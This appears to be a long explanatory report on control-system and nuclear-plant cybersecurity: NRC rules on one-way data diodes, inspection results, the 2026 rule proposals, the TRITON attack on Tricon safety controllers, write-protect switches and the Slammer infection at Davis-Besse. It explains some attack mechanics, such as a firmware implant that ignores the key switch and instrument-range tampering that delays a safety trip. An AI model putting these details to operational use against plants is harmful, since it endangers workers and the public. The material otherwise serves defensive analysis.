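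The regulation covers emergency preparedness, but the draft guide's list of functions for Level 4 includes only safety, security and functions important to safety. The list probably omits emergency preparedness because emergency staff have to exchange messages with people off the site, and an outward diode would block incoming messages.

A plant can also isolate individual devices within a level. The draft accepts having no digital path between a critical asset and other digital equipment as a way to meet many of the regulation's requirements, and it suggests using analogue signals at strategic points. For example, an analogue sensor can represent pressure by the strength of an electric current. The current can indicate a false pressure, but it can't carry a program into a device that only measures its strength.

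### Why a diode alone does not satisfy the regulation

The NRC considers that a plant relying on a data diode alone would not meet the regulation. According to the draft, an attacker can bypass the diode through any attack path it leaves open, such as the supply chain or portable media. The agency therefore expects plants to combine the diode with measures that can detect an unauthorised change to a critical asset, limit the damage and restore normal operation.

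Diodes are particularly weak at detecting attacks. The guide's architecture calls for boundary devices that can both detect and prevent attacks from the lower level. An outward diode has no receiver on the protected side, so nobody there can tell when someone in the office tries to send commands. The plant needs separate monitoring on the office side to notice the attempt.

Software updates have to come in by some other route. In one method the draft accepts for updating a device behind a diode, the plant checks that the update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way. In practice, staff carry the update in, often on a USB drive, and scan it. This is Biba's looser ring policy, under which a system may accept something less trustworthy after checking it. The scan can catch malware only if it resembles something the scanner's makers have seen. A skilled attacker can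 write a new program that passes, so the scan's protection, unlike the diode's, depends on the attacker's ability.

Under the guide, the plant's staff should also inspect each critical asset, trace every connection into and out of it to the far end, and then resolve any discrepancy with the plant's records, including undocumented connections. If they can't follow a cable all the way, they may use an electronic test instead. Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had an undocumented connection when the Slammer worm reached its network in 2003.

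### Faults in non-safety equipment

The NRC's design criteria for reactors required separation between protection and control systems long before any rules on hacking existed. General Design Criterion 24 requires that the protection system still work when a control system fails. It also requires designers to limit connections between the two systems so that safety is not significantly impaired. The criterion applies to any failure, whether deliberately caused or not.

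A one-way link out of the protection system helps to meet this requirement by keeping faults in other computers from affecting it. Suppose the computer that displays the reactor's pressure develops a fault and floods its network with packets. On a two-way link, the protection system's computer would spend time receiving and discarding them. A data diode stops them from arriving. If the link uses optical fibre, it also carries no electric current, so a short circuit in the display computer can't damage the protection system through the link.

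The lack of acknowledgements, which makes file transfers through a diode awkward, is useful in a protection system. A program that waits for a reply may stall if the receiving machine has crashed. Software that sends readings through a diode must send each one and carry on without a reply, so a failure on the receiving side cannot hold it up.

Even with a diode between Levels 4 and 3, the plant still has to separate equipment within Level 4 to meet the safety criterion. The guide puts both safety functions and functions that are only important to safety at Level 4, and its architecture may let systems on the same level communicate. A faulty or compromised system at Level 4 could therefore disturb the protection system with no diode between them.

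Security measures can interfere with safety. In the draft guide, the NRC tells plants not to apply a security control that makes a safety function respond too slowly or adds undesirable complexity, and to protect the device another way. When a plant proposes security features inside a new digital safety system, the agency's reviewers check that they do not make the system less reliable. A diode is attractive because it can sit outside the safety computer, whereas virus-scanning software would have to run on that computer.

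### What inspectors have found

Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors identified 339 "performance deficiencies" in plants' cybersecurity, or about six per plant. These involved 73 of the template's 147 security controls, which are individual measures such as restricting access or training staff. Cybersecurity has produced more findings than any other part of the NRC's security inspections since 2022, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General.

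The auditors' chart groups the deficiencies by their human or organisational cause, such as poor documentation, training or management of changes. It doesn't separate a missing signature from a cable that bypassed a diode, so the total is weak evidence about whether the physical barriers work. The total does show that plants often fall short of their own plans in some respect, and a barrier that depends on a complete record of connections is less reliable when staff neglect that record.

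Part of the total may reflect disagreement about what the plans require. Some plant owners told the auditors that the guidance was unclear and that inspectors interpreted it differently. The auditors watched one inspection and saw several such disputes. They concluded that RG 5.71 and NEI 08-09 are too general to establish how fully a plant must implement each control, and that the NRC had issued nothing more specific. Plant staff learned what the agency expected from unrecorded conversations at inspections and conferences.

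Two inspectors normally spend about 35 hours each on site over five days. They choose a sample of systems beforehand and walk through the plant to examine them. This leaves most of the tracing to the plant's own staff, and the inspectors could miss a bypass on a system outside the sample.

Inspections are also becoming less frequent. Each plant had one every two years from 2022 to 2025, but from 2026 the interval is three years, which cuts the annual number from 27 to 19. Each team also loses one of its two outside contractors. Of the NRC's 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, eight had less than a year's experience at the time of the audit. The longer interval hardly matters for a diode itself, but if a contractor leaves a bypass cable in place the week after an inspection and the plant's staff overlook it, inspectors may have no chance to find it for almost three years.

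Some evidence supports the longer interval. The Inspector General's office judged the inspection programme fundamentally sound and able to adapt to new threats. The number of findings had fallen since 2022, and inspectors reported that most plants had made no significant changes to their security programmes since 2021. But the auditors added that new problems still appeared at each site, so plants may not follow their security programmes even when those programmes are stable.

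Reports of actual attacks are even less informative about the barriers. Since 2015 the NRC has had a separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.77, that requires plants to notify it of certain cyberattacks. In June 2026 the NRC disclosed that no plant had ever submitted a notification under this regulation. The agency explained that plants had instead used its older channels for safety and security events, so the lack of notifications does not mean that no incidents occurred.

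### Rules that start from the consequences

In March 2026 the NRC added a second cybersecurity regulation for new reactors, 10 CFR 73.110. It starts from the harm that a cyberattack could cause, whereas the existing regulation, which developed around large reactors cooled by ordinary water, starts from the functions and devices that a plant must protect. The NRC issued the new regulation with Part 53, a set of licensing rules meant to suit many kinds of reactor. Part 53 applicants may follow either regulation.

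The NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), also known as RG 5.96, is the guide to the new regulation. A plant must protect itself against cyberattacks that could lead to either of two consequences:

- an attack impairs functions that prevent a release of radioactive material large enough to exceed set dose limits outside the plant;
- an attack impairs the digital equipment that the plant needs for its physical security.

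The guide's analysis has three tiers. The plant first considers accidents and intrusions that a cyberattack could cause in the facility as a whole. It then identifies the functions an adversary would have to disturb, and finally the technical steps the adversary would have to take against particular systems. The plant uses the results to determine which systems are critical and which of those are the most critical.

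If designers can show that a small reactor cooled by natural circulation would keep its fuel intact whatever its computers did, a cyberattack could not cause the first consequence. The designers might then need strong barriers only around the physical security equipment. Such a reactor would resist even a very skilled attacker because its protection, like a diode's, would be physical and would not depend on software, unless the analysis had overlooked a way for the computers to do harm. This flexibility particularly interests developers who hope to operate new reactors remotely, because remote operation requires sending commands into the plant.

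Both approaches exclude some attacks that would be very expensive for a plant. RG 5.96 takes its definition of an "adverse impact" from RG 5.71. Under that definition, an attack on a support system has no adverse impact if it makes a safety system operate as designed or fail in a safe state, and does not lead to radiological sabotage. If an attacker had caused the 2008 shutdown at Hatch, the attack would probably not have met the definition, even though the plant lost two days of production. The NRC is concerned with radiation, so its rules are a poor guide to how well a plant protects its output.

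*Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also recommends a "graded approach" that uses security levels and zones to match protection to consequences. A level is the degree of protection a function needs, and a zone is a group of systems that share a level and a boundary. The American architecture uses much the same idea, but the IAEA's guidance binds plants only if their government adopts it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets outcomes and asks each operator to justify its methods in a security plan that the regulator must approve.

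### The proposal of June 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and reduce reactor security burdens that he considered unnecessary. In response, the agency proposed a security rule on June 23, 2026. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh argued that the existing regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*.

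The NRC acknowledges in its notice that 10 CFR 73.54 is already performance-based, so the agency's description of the package as a move from detailed prescriptions to performance-based rules fits the cybersecurity part poorly. Operating plants would stay under 10 CFR 73.54. The main change is that companies applying to build reactors under the older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, could choose between that regulation and the consequence-based 10 CFR 73.110, as Part 53 applicants already can. The proposal would also abolish the separate cyberattack notifications, which no plant has ever made, and have plants report cyberattacks through the older channels.

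The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists several draft guides that accompany the proposed rule. One of them, DG-5085, would become Revision 2 of RG 5.71 and remove about 19% of the guide's security controls, or about 28 based on the auditors' count of 147. The NRC says the cut would shift attention from general cybersecurity hygiene to safety and security. Plants could also take credit for good practices they already use that the guide does not list.

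The NRC does not mention data diodes or one-way flow in its explanation of these changes. The cut would not automatically relieve existing plants of their commitments, because 54 of the 55 based their plans on NEI 08-09 rather than RG 5.71. A plant that committed to a one-way device in its plan would still have to meet that commitment until it changed the plan.

Another draft guide, DG-5103, would extend RG 5.96 to reactors under the older licensing rules. The NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) presents it as one acceptable method, so a company could still propose a different arrangement of barriers.

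The proposal would directly relax one air-gap requirement, which protects sensitive files rather than a control network. Plants hold "safeguards information", unclassified but sensitive details of how they defend themselves, and current rules let them store it only on standalone computers. The NRC wants to let staff view it from networked computers while the files stay on a protected server. It argues that standalone computers are a significant burden, especially for companies designing new reactors, and that cybersecurity has matured since it wrote the rule. The change would give an attacker no path to a safety controller, but encryption and access controls would protect the files instead of isolation. A sufficiently skilled attacker might defeat those and learn how the plant's defences work.

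RG 5.96 has been final since March 2026, but the NRC issued the June rule and its guides only as proposals and took comments on them until July 27. Plants would have 180 days to comply after the NRC published a final rule, so even a rule published the day after comments closed would not have required compliance before late January 2027.

The published criticism has concerned other parts of the package. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman objects that owners could dismiss their armed response forces and rely on local police, and that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident did in 1979. He does not mention cybersecurity. He believes the package is meant to save owners money, and the NRC estimates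 that it would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

Lyman criticises the recent elimination of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. According to the Inspector General's audit, a branch of that office wrote the guidance for cybersecurity inspections, trained the inspectors and supplied them with technical experts. If the NRC does not keep that expertise elsewhere, it could become less able to tell whether a cable bypasses any of the one-way devices in plants' plans, even if the plants retain all of them.

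## The key switch on the safety controllers attacked in Saudi Arabia in 2017

In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant over its network and loaded a malicious program into them. The controllers had a key switch that, in its normal position, would have stopped the program from loading, but someone had left it in the position that allows programming. Turning the key back afterwards would have been too late, because the controller's software reads the key's position and the attackers had already altered that software.

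### What each position permits

The controllers were Tricons, made by Schneider Electric and previously by Invensys. A Tricon runs its safety program on three main processors at once and compares their results, so one processor can fail without stopping the plant. Engineers write and load the program with TriStation, an application on an engineering workstation. Invensys' *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010), a filing for the NRC, lists four positions for the key.

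| Position | What a computer on the network can do |
|---|---|
| RUN | Read values but change nothing |
| REMOTE | Read values, and change those program variables that the designers marked as writable |
| PROGRAM | Control the Tricon from TriStation and load new programs |
| STOP | The safety program no longer runs |

Suppose a Tricon protects a refinery furnace. With the key in RUN, a control-room computer can read the temperature at which the Tricon will cut off the fuel. In REMOTE, it can also raise that limit if the designers made it writable. In PROGRAM, an engineer or an intruder at the engineer's workstation can replace the logic. Invensys expects plants to leave the switch in RUN, remove the key and store it securely.

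A Tricon can keep protecting the plant while the key is in PROGRAM. According to *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis of the malware by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, engineers have to stop the running program to load a complete new one, but they can load changes while it runs. The plant therefore doesn't have to shut down for every small correction. Leaving the key in PROGRAM by mistake also doesn't affect the process or the readings on the screens, so nobody has a reason to check the cabinet.

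### The route to the controllers

The victim was a petrochemical plant, according to Wikipedia's *Triton (malware)*. The malware is known as TRITON, TRISIS and HatMan. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* reports that the attackers got into the company's network and moved from there through the plant's network to the safety system. The US government attributes the malware to TsNIIKhM, a research institute controlled by the Russian state.

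Andrew Kling of Schneider said in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* that the plant had connected its safety system to a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network that outside computers can reach. He said the attackers broke into a Windows workstation used for the Tricons and found the key in PROGRAM. A data diode that only let data leave the safety network would have blocked this route, whatever the position of the key.

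In August 2017 the malware set off a safe shutdown of the process, which Automation World's *Triton Gone Wild* describes as the appropriate response for a safety system. The exact trigger is unclear. In CISA's tests, some attempts to load the program made at least one main processor fault, and something similar may have happened at the plant. CISA thinks it very likely that the attackers had a separate tool for disturbing the process itself, though nobody had found one by 2019. If the plant had not shut down, the implant could have stayed in the controllers until the attackers were ready to use both it and that tool.

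Schneider argued that the malware would have failed if the plant had followed recommended procedures, SecurityWeek reported. Schneider had an obvious interest in making this argument, but CISA's analysis supports it for the malware that investigators recovered, which checks that the key permits programming before it tries to load anything. The argument leaves out a previously unknown flaw in the Tricon's firmware, the permanent software that runs the device. Schneider and CISA found that the malware got in because of the plant's mistake with the key, then exploited this flaw to take over the controller. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an earlier analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, had found that the malware relied on no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products.

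### What turning the key back would have changed

An ordinary program on a Tricon has limited rights and cannot alter the firmware. The attackers' program used the flaw to get full rights and placed an implant in the copy of the firmware running in memory. The software on the workstation then overwrote the program with an empty one, leaving the implant in place. In Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, Schneider's engineers describe the implant as running with the machine's highest privileges and waiting for instructions.

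The implant takes its instructions from specially made network messages, which any computer on the safety network can send. It can read the controller's memory, change it or run new code, and CISA found that it does so "regardless of the key switch position", RUN included. Turning the key to RUN after the implant was installed would have blocked the normal way of loading programs, but the attackers no longer needed it.

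CISA worked out from the implant's code that it could operate with the key in RUN. Its testers also ran their own code on a Tricon using a copy of the implant, but they had fixed bugs in that copy, so the attackers' version was probably less reliable. At the plant, the key was already in PROGRAM, and no published account describes the attackers using the implant against a controller in RUN.

A full reset removes the implant, because its changes exist only in working memory. But a plant is unlikely to reset a safety controller often, because it usually has to stop the process or do without some of its protection for a while. Careful use of the key shortens the time in which an attacker can install the implant, without limiting how long it then stays. If engineers need PROGRAM for four hours a year, the key is in RUN for the other 8,756 hours, or 99.95% of the time. An attacker who already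 controls the workstation can still wait for those four hours, install the implant and keep control until the next full reset, perhaps years later.

### A "physical interlock" that software reads

*Tricon Applications in Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems* (2012), a filing by the manufacturer, Invensys, calls the key a "physical interlock" that prevents the main processors from accepting write messages in RUN. In the filing's description of the switch, turning the key changes a number that the processors read but doesn't disconnect anything, though the phrase suggests that it does. The switch has three sets of contacts, one for each main processor, and each processor reads its set as a two-digit binary number: 00 for STOP, 01 for PROGRAM, 10 for RUN and 11 for REMOTE. The three processors vote on the number, and the result determines what the Tricon allows.

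The vote protects the Tricon against broken parts. If one set of contacts fails and a processor reads 01 instead of 10, the other two outvote it. But an attacker who has changed the firmware doesn't need to falsify any of the three readings, because the altered firmware can carry out the attacker's command even when all three processors read the key as being in RUN.

Invensys also describes a way to change a set point with the key in RUN. A technician turns a second switch, which belongs to one instrument, and the safety program then accepts new values within a limited range for a limited time. This feature is sensible for maintenance, but it is also further evidence that the key does not cut the circuit that carries new values, because the program could not receive them if it did.

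The manufacturer's description and CISA's analysis therefore agree that the Tricon's firmware reads the key's position and enforces the corresponding restrictions. This makes the switch a software control, though one operated by a physical key. It still has some advantages over a password, since a remote attacker cannot turn the key and a guard can see its position.

CISA lists firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4 as vulnerable, but the NRC reviewed version 10.5.1, according to its *Invensys Triconex V10 Audit Report*. The malware as found would not have worked on the newer version, and CISA didn't know whether modified malware would. The difference matters less for the key than for the malware, because enforcing the key's position still depends on the firmware after one flaw is patched.

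### Does the switch break a circuit?

The NRC had already set out a stricter standard in *DI&C-ISG-04* (2007), its interim guidance for reviewing digital safety systems. The guidance recommends that plants use hardwired interlocks or unplug the maintenance equipment to prevent changes to safety software during operation. If a workstation could reach several of a reactor's redundant sets of safety equipment, a physical restriction, either a disconnected cable or a key switch, should limit it to one set at a time. The key switch must open the data circuit or block it with hardwired logic, and a restriction that relies on software is "not acceptable".

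The guidance gives an AND gate as an example of hardwired logic. An AND gate is a small circuit with two inputs, and its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The data arrive at one input (d) and the key controls the other (k), so the output is

w = d AND k

When the key is in the protected position, k = 0 and therefore w = 0 for every possible d. No message can get through, however cleverly someone has composed it. In a Tricon, the corresponding expression is

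w = f(d, k)

where f is whatever the firmware does with the message and the key's position. The manufacturer wrote f so that it rejects write commands in RUN. An attacker who can rewrite the firmware can substitute another f that ignores k.

One test of any write-protect switch is whether it would still prevent a write if the device were already running an attacker's program. The best way to find out is to get the circuit diagram and follow the wires from the switch. If they lead to the data line or to the memory chip's write control, the switch breaks the circuit. If they lead only to an input that a processor reads, an attacker's program could ignore the switch's position and write anyway.

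Manufacturers may not provide a circuit diagram, but the manual often shows whether software helps enforce the key's setting. If a key position allows changes to some variables but not others, as REMOTE does on the Tricon, software must be involved, because an open circuit would block changes to all of them. Software must also be involved if a program can make exceptions. A screen that displays the key's position shows that software reads the switch, but not that software enforces the setting, since the NRC's guidance allows software to record the state of a hardwired switch.

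Reading the key in software is practical because a Tricon in RUN still has to answer requests for readings, and those requests arrive over the same connection as commands to change something. A switch that disconnected the incoming circuit would block both. The controller would then have to send its readings without being asked, as a system behind a data diode does.

A designer could instead protect the controller's memory and leave the connection alone, but no switch can make all of the working memory read-only, because the controller constantly writes to it to record new readings and run its timers. The HatMan implant altered the copy of the firmware running in working memory and disabled a check that compares it with the stored copy. A hardware lock on the stored copy would have passed the circuit test, but it would not have stopped the implant. It would only have guaranteed that the controller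 restarted with clean firmware. A buyer should therefore ask which memory a switch protects, as well as how it protects it.

### Jumpers, mode switches and write-protect pins

A jumper is a small removable connector that joins two pins on a circuit board. Many pressure and temperature instruments have one, or a tiny switch that does the same job, to prevent changes to their settings. Those settings matter even if nobody can touch the safety controller. Many instruments represent a reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. For a pressure p and a measuring range from 0 to R, the current is

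I = 4 + 16 × p/R

A pressure instrument with a range of 100 bar outputs 20 milliamps at 100 bar. If someone changes its range to 200 bar, it outputs only 12 milliamps at the same pressure, and a safety controller that still assumes a range of 100 bar reads this as 50 bar. A controller set to trip at 80 bar would then not trip until the real pressure reached 160 bar.

Typically the instrument's processor reads the jumper, and its firmware rejects changes while the jumper is in the protected position. Such a jumper fails the test for the same reason as the Tricon's key. It does block ordinary configuration commands sent from a workstation, which are all an attacker needs if no protection is on. Moving the jumper usually means going out into the plant and opening the instrument's housing. Staff are therefore less likely to forget it in the wrong position, but those who adjust instruments often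 also have a reason never to switch the protection on.

The mode keys on ordinary controllers can work differently from the Tricon's. On Rockwell's controllers, the positions are Run, Remote and Program. In Remote, engineering software can switch the controller between running and programming, so whoever controls the workstation can choose the mode. On a Tricon, REMOTE only lets other computers change certain variables. A technician who has learned one make of controller could easily misjudge what Remote allows on another.

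These keys confuse people even without an attacker. Dragos describes technicians who turn the key from Program to Remote and expect the controller to start running its program. It doesn't start until they turn the key to Run and back to Remote, or change the mode from the workstation. The controller's program can also read the key's position through a variable. Each model's manufacturer would have to confirm whether a circuit also enforces any restrictions.

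Write-protect pins on memory chips come closest to passing the test. A pin is one of the chip's metal contacts, and on some simple chips a voltage on it blocks all writing. The flash chips that store firmware usually have a few protection bits that mark part of the memory as read-only, and the right voltage on the pin locks those bits. The chip's circuits then reject any write to the marked part, even if the main processor is running an attacker's code.

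This protection depends on how the manufacturer has used the chip. If nobody set the protection bits, the pin locks them in the off state and the memory stays writable. Some flash chips also have a faster mode in which the same pin carries data and no longer protects the memory. The pin may also be connected to an output that the processor controls, so software can unlock the chip and the design fails the test. Even a properly wired pin protects only the stored firmware, so an implant like HatMan could still remain in working memory until the next reset.

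### Keys left in PROGRAM

There seems to be no published survey of how often plants leave their keys in PROGRAM. The Saudi plant is only one case, and Kling's account doesn't explain why its key was in that position. The most likely reason is convenience, since an engineer can then load changes from a desk without someone going to the cabinet to turn the key before and after each one. Governments have kept repeating the advice not to leave keys in PROGRAM, which suggests that they don't consider the problem solved, but this is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

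The usual remedy is an alarm. In its 2017 alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to display an alarm on operators' screens whenever a Tricon's key is in PROGRAM, and to remove the key and secure it. A 2020 US advisory, copied in the vulnerability database GCVE, also recommends an alarm.

A Tricon's safety program can read the key's position, but the plant's engineers have to write the logic that turns it into an alarm. Invensys raised this in its comments on the NRC's draft evaluation of the Tricon for nuclear plants. The company proposed saying that the program "can" provide an output for a control room alarm when the key leaves RUN, and the NRC staff accepted the wording, according to the agency's *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*.

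In the same exchange, Invensys asked the NRC to describe the connection between TriStation and a working safety controller as "controlled" through plant procedures instead of "prevented", and the staff agreed. Much of the protection therefore depends on people following those procedures. The staff also accepted the term "physical interlock" for the key. The NRC approved the Tricon for reactor protection systems in April 2012, according to Control Global's *U.S. NRC Certifies Invensys' Triconex Controller Version 10* (2012).

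Invensys expects nuclear plants to use safeguards besides the key switch. Under its 2012 filing, a programmer needs one key to open the cabinet, another to turn the switch, a password and the current version of the program. Plants can set alarms for both the cabinet door and the switch. Staff are expected to take the affected equipment out of service before they connect the workstation. A plant can also program the Tricon to halt whenever someone turns the key to PROGRAM. Staff would then notice if someone forgot to turn the key back, because the controller would stay stopped until somebody dealt with it, but the plant could no longer make changes while the controller runs.

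An alarm on the key's position helps when someone forgets to turn the key back to RUN, but it is a poor defence against an implant. Once the implant is in place, the attacker can rewrite the controller's memory with the key in RUN, which doesn't trigger the alarm. The alarm also comes from a program inside that controller, so an implant with full rights could presumably suppress it. A separate contact on the switch, wired straight to an alarm panel, would prevent this suppression but still wouldn't detect changes made with the key in RUN.

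### Schneider's changes since 2017

After the attack, Schneider announced a patch for the flaw and a tool to detect and remove the malware on controllers. In CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, the company strongly recommends upgrading to its newer Tricon CX, whose version 11.4 complies with IEC 62443, an international standard for industrial cybersecurity. Newer Tricons also use a different type of processor, so attackers would need a different version of the malware.

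Schneider's predecessor released Tricon version 10.5.0 in August 2009, according to the 2020 advisory. The malware worked only on versions 10.0 to 10.4, so the Saudi plant was probably running firmware that had been superseded eight years earlier. Because industrial equipment stays in service for so long, many other plants may still be running old Tricons that they haven't upgraded.

CISA is sceptical of the software defences. A Tricon can restrict access to a list of network addresses, but an attacker who has taken over the engineering workstation is already using an approved address. Later Triconex devices can require a digital signature on new programs. The certificates needed to sign them are on the same workstation, so an attacker there could sign his own program, and CISA calls the measure a stopgap at best. If the key is in RUN, the attacker at least has to wait for an engineer to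 turn it before loading a program.

Such an attack probably also takes less skill now. Automation World reports that Schneider itself uploaded a file containing the backbone of the malware to VirusTotal, a public malware repository. CISA warned that other groups could use the published parts to build similar attacks, including on other systems, and the FBI expects sophisticated attackers to keep targeting safety systems of every make. A switch that firmware reads gives less protection as more people learn how to alter the firmware, but this knowledge doesn't help them get past a switch that breaks the write circuit.

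Compliance with a security standard does not show which kind of switch a controller has, so buyers of new models still have to ask where the wires from the key lead. For existing controllers, CISA mainly advises keeping attackers from reaching them. The 2020 advisory tells plants to put safety systems on isolated networks and never to connect a TriStation workstation to any other network. A plant that follows this advice has to be sure that its safety network is isolated.

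## Davis-Besse in 2003 and other networks wrongly thought isolated

Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio believed that a firewall protected their network. In January 2003, a computer worm entered through a connection that bypassed the firewall, so a better firewall would not have stopped it. The worm disabled two monitoring systems for hours.

### A telephone line behind the firewall

The worm, Slammer, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000. In an information notice to plants, the NRC (2003) explained that an infected server sent 376-byte packets to random addresses, and that any vulnerable server that received one became infected. The packets used UDP, so the worm needed no reply from the target server and could have crossed a data diode that pointed inward, if the software on either side had let the packets pass.

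FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, had a corporate firewall that blocked UDP traffic to the port Slammer used. But a consultant who supplied software for one of FirstEnergy's servers had a T1 line (a leased digital telephone line) into the corporate network behind that firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company, crossed the T1 line into the corporate network and spread from there to the plant network. FirstEnergy put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks only after the incident.

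The plant's computers slowed in the morning as the worm's packets filled the network. By 4:50 p.m. staff had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows operators the most important reactor readings in one place, and it stayed down for 4 hours 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. the plant process computer was down too, and it stayed down for 6 hours 9 minutes. Like the implant in the Saudi safety controllers, Slammer existed only in working memory, so staff removed it by shutting down the server.

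One cause was a missing patch, which Microsoft had released six months earlier but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about. The other was the T1 line. The NRC's order of February 2002 had alerted plants to connections that bypass their defences, but FirstEnergy's IT staff had dealt with the order without telling the plant's computer engineers what they had done. After the incident, the company required its network staff to document every external connection, so presumably no complete list had existed.

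The NRC issued its notice seven months after the infection. According to CBS News, the agency explained that FirstEnergy had only recently acknowledged how much the worm had disrupted. Infections with milder effects may never become public, so the number of published cases is a poor guide to how often plants have such lines.

### Why the reactor was in no danger

Davis-Besse had been offline since February 2002, when workers found a 6-by-5-inch hole in the reactor's head, according to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). The safety display also had an analogue backup, which the worm did not affect, and the plant's control and protection functions kept working. In a press release, the NRC (2003) added that, under its rules, a safety-related system must either stand apart from other systems or only send data to them.

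The NRC had told Congressman Edward Markey that the reactor contained no fuel at the time of the infection. In *Infection of the Davis Besse Nuclear Plant by the "Slammer" Worm* (2003), a letter to the NRC's chairman, Markey replied that future worms could not be expected to infect only empty reactors, and asked what would have happened if the reactor had been running. He also asked how two systems that help operators monitor a plant could have no bearing on its safety.

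The reactor was empty by luck, but the analogue backup and the separate protection system were part of the design and would also have been there at full power, so Slammer would probably not have prevented a safe shutdown. Markey was right about the monitoring, though. Operators would have had to monitor a running reactor without their main displays for about five hours, and any other fault in that time would have been harder to diagnose. FirstEnergy had not broken any NRC requirement, because the cybersecurity regulation for nuclear plants came six years later.

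### Crossed barriers and missing barriers

At Natanz in Iran, someone carried malicious software across an existing air gap on a USB drive. At Davis-Besse, the worm took a route that had no barrier. These problems have different remedies, though news reports tend to describe both as a failure of isolation. A plant can make a barrier harder to cross by choosing a better one or by controlling what people carry in. If the barrier is missing, the plant has to find the undeclared connection, and money spent on protecting the declared one is wasted until it does.

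They also differ in what an attacker needs. Crossing a working barrier takes an unknown flaw, a stolen password or a person willing or careless enough to carry a drive. Slammer had none of these and got in by sending packets to random addresses. A data diode between the corporate and plant networks would have kept it out of the plant network, because the T1 line came in on the corporate side. A diode in place of the corporate firewall would not have helped, because the T1 line bypassed that firewall.

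### What assessors found

In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the cybersecurity centre of the US Department of Homeland Security, told a congressional subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his teams had never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. He said there were 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published the transcript as *Cybersecurity* (2011).

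This doesn't by itself show that anyone was mistaken. Companies have good reasons to connect the two networks, and staff may have known about some of the 11 connections and protected them with firewalls. McGurk later left the government for a private company, Centripetal Networks. In FedScoop's *Industrial control systems at high risk*, he put the total at over 500 assessments and said that the owners had told him every time that no connection existed, and had always been wrong. One connection he described was a printer that the office and the control network shared to save money.

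Those 500 sites were not a random sample, because the department made assessments only when a company asked, including 75 in the year before the hearing. If the sample had been random, the share of truly separate networks would be at most about 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Companies with a real air gap may see no reason to ask, so the sample could understate that share. But companies that ask probably care more about security than those that don't, which could bias it the other way. The 0.6% is therefore not a usable estimate for industry as a whole, but 500 wrong assurances are strong evidence that an owner's word isn't enough.

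### Surveys and scans since then

The newest figures come mostly from surveys. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. About a fifth of them worked in energy. Of all respondents, 31% had no formal central inventory of the remote access points to their control systems, or no inventory at all. Such an organisation cannot know whether its control network is isolated. In the past year, 22% had suffered an incident, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. That is about 36 organisations if each respondent came from a different one.

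About a third of the nearly 700 respondents to the next year's survey reported an incident, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. Part of the rise may come from a different set of respondents or better detection.

In a separate SANS survey on AI threats, 44% of respondents named devices reachable from the internet as a first point of entry, up from 33% in 2025, and 24% named compromised removable media, up from 15%. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports these percentages without a sample size. Reachable devices mostly point to a missing barrier, while removable media carries an attack across an existing one, so on this evidence missing barriers are the more common problem. Attackers also find exposed devices faster than before, and 39% of respondents had seen automated scanning and exploitation of them.

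In the third quarter of 2026, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky blocked malicious software on 19.17% of the control-system computers it monitors, and on 22.71% of those in electric power, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского»: количество промышленных киберугроз в мире выросло сразу в шести секторах* (2026). The internet was the main source. Evgeny Goncharov, who heads Kaspersky's industrial team, said the share should ideally be zero, since anything the software blocks has already passed the site's outer defences. But the count covers only Kaspersky's customers and includes building automation and biometric systems as well as power stations. A truly isolated computer also can't easily send statistics to Kaspersky, so the sample probably leaves out many of the best-protected machines.

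Internet scans find exposed devices without relying on questionnaires. Project SHINE, a two-year study published in 2014, found more than 2 million devices related to industrial control that responded over the public internet, according to FedScoop. That number is too old to describe the present. Scans don't detect isolated devices, so they can't show what fraction of plants are exposed. They also don't show whether a device's owner knew it was reachable.

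According to SANS Institute's *8 Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*, the most consequential attacker activity of 2025 relied more on old weaknesses in companies' network layouts than on new malware.

### How isolation decays

A plant that is isolated when it opens can lose that isolation without anyone deciding to end it. A supplier fits a modem so that its engineers can diagnose a turbine remotely, and the modem stays when the contract ends. A contractor's temporary cable stays in place after an outage. A replacement laptop arrives with a wireless card that the old one lacked. When two companies merge and their IT departments join the business networks, a control network that had one connection to the smaller company gains a path to everything the larger one owns. If the office and the control network share passwords, an intruder who steals them in the office can use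 any existing link between the two. Muncaster lists shared credentials among the leading types of incident.

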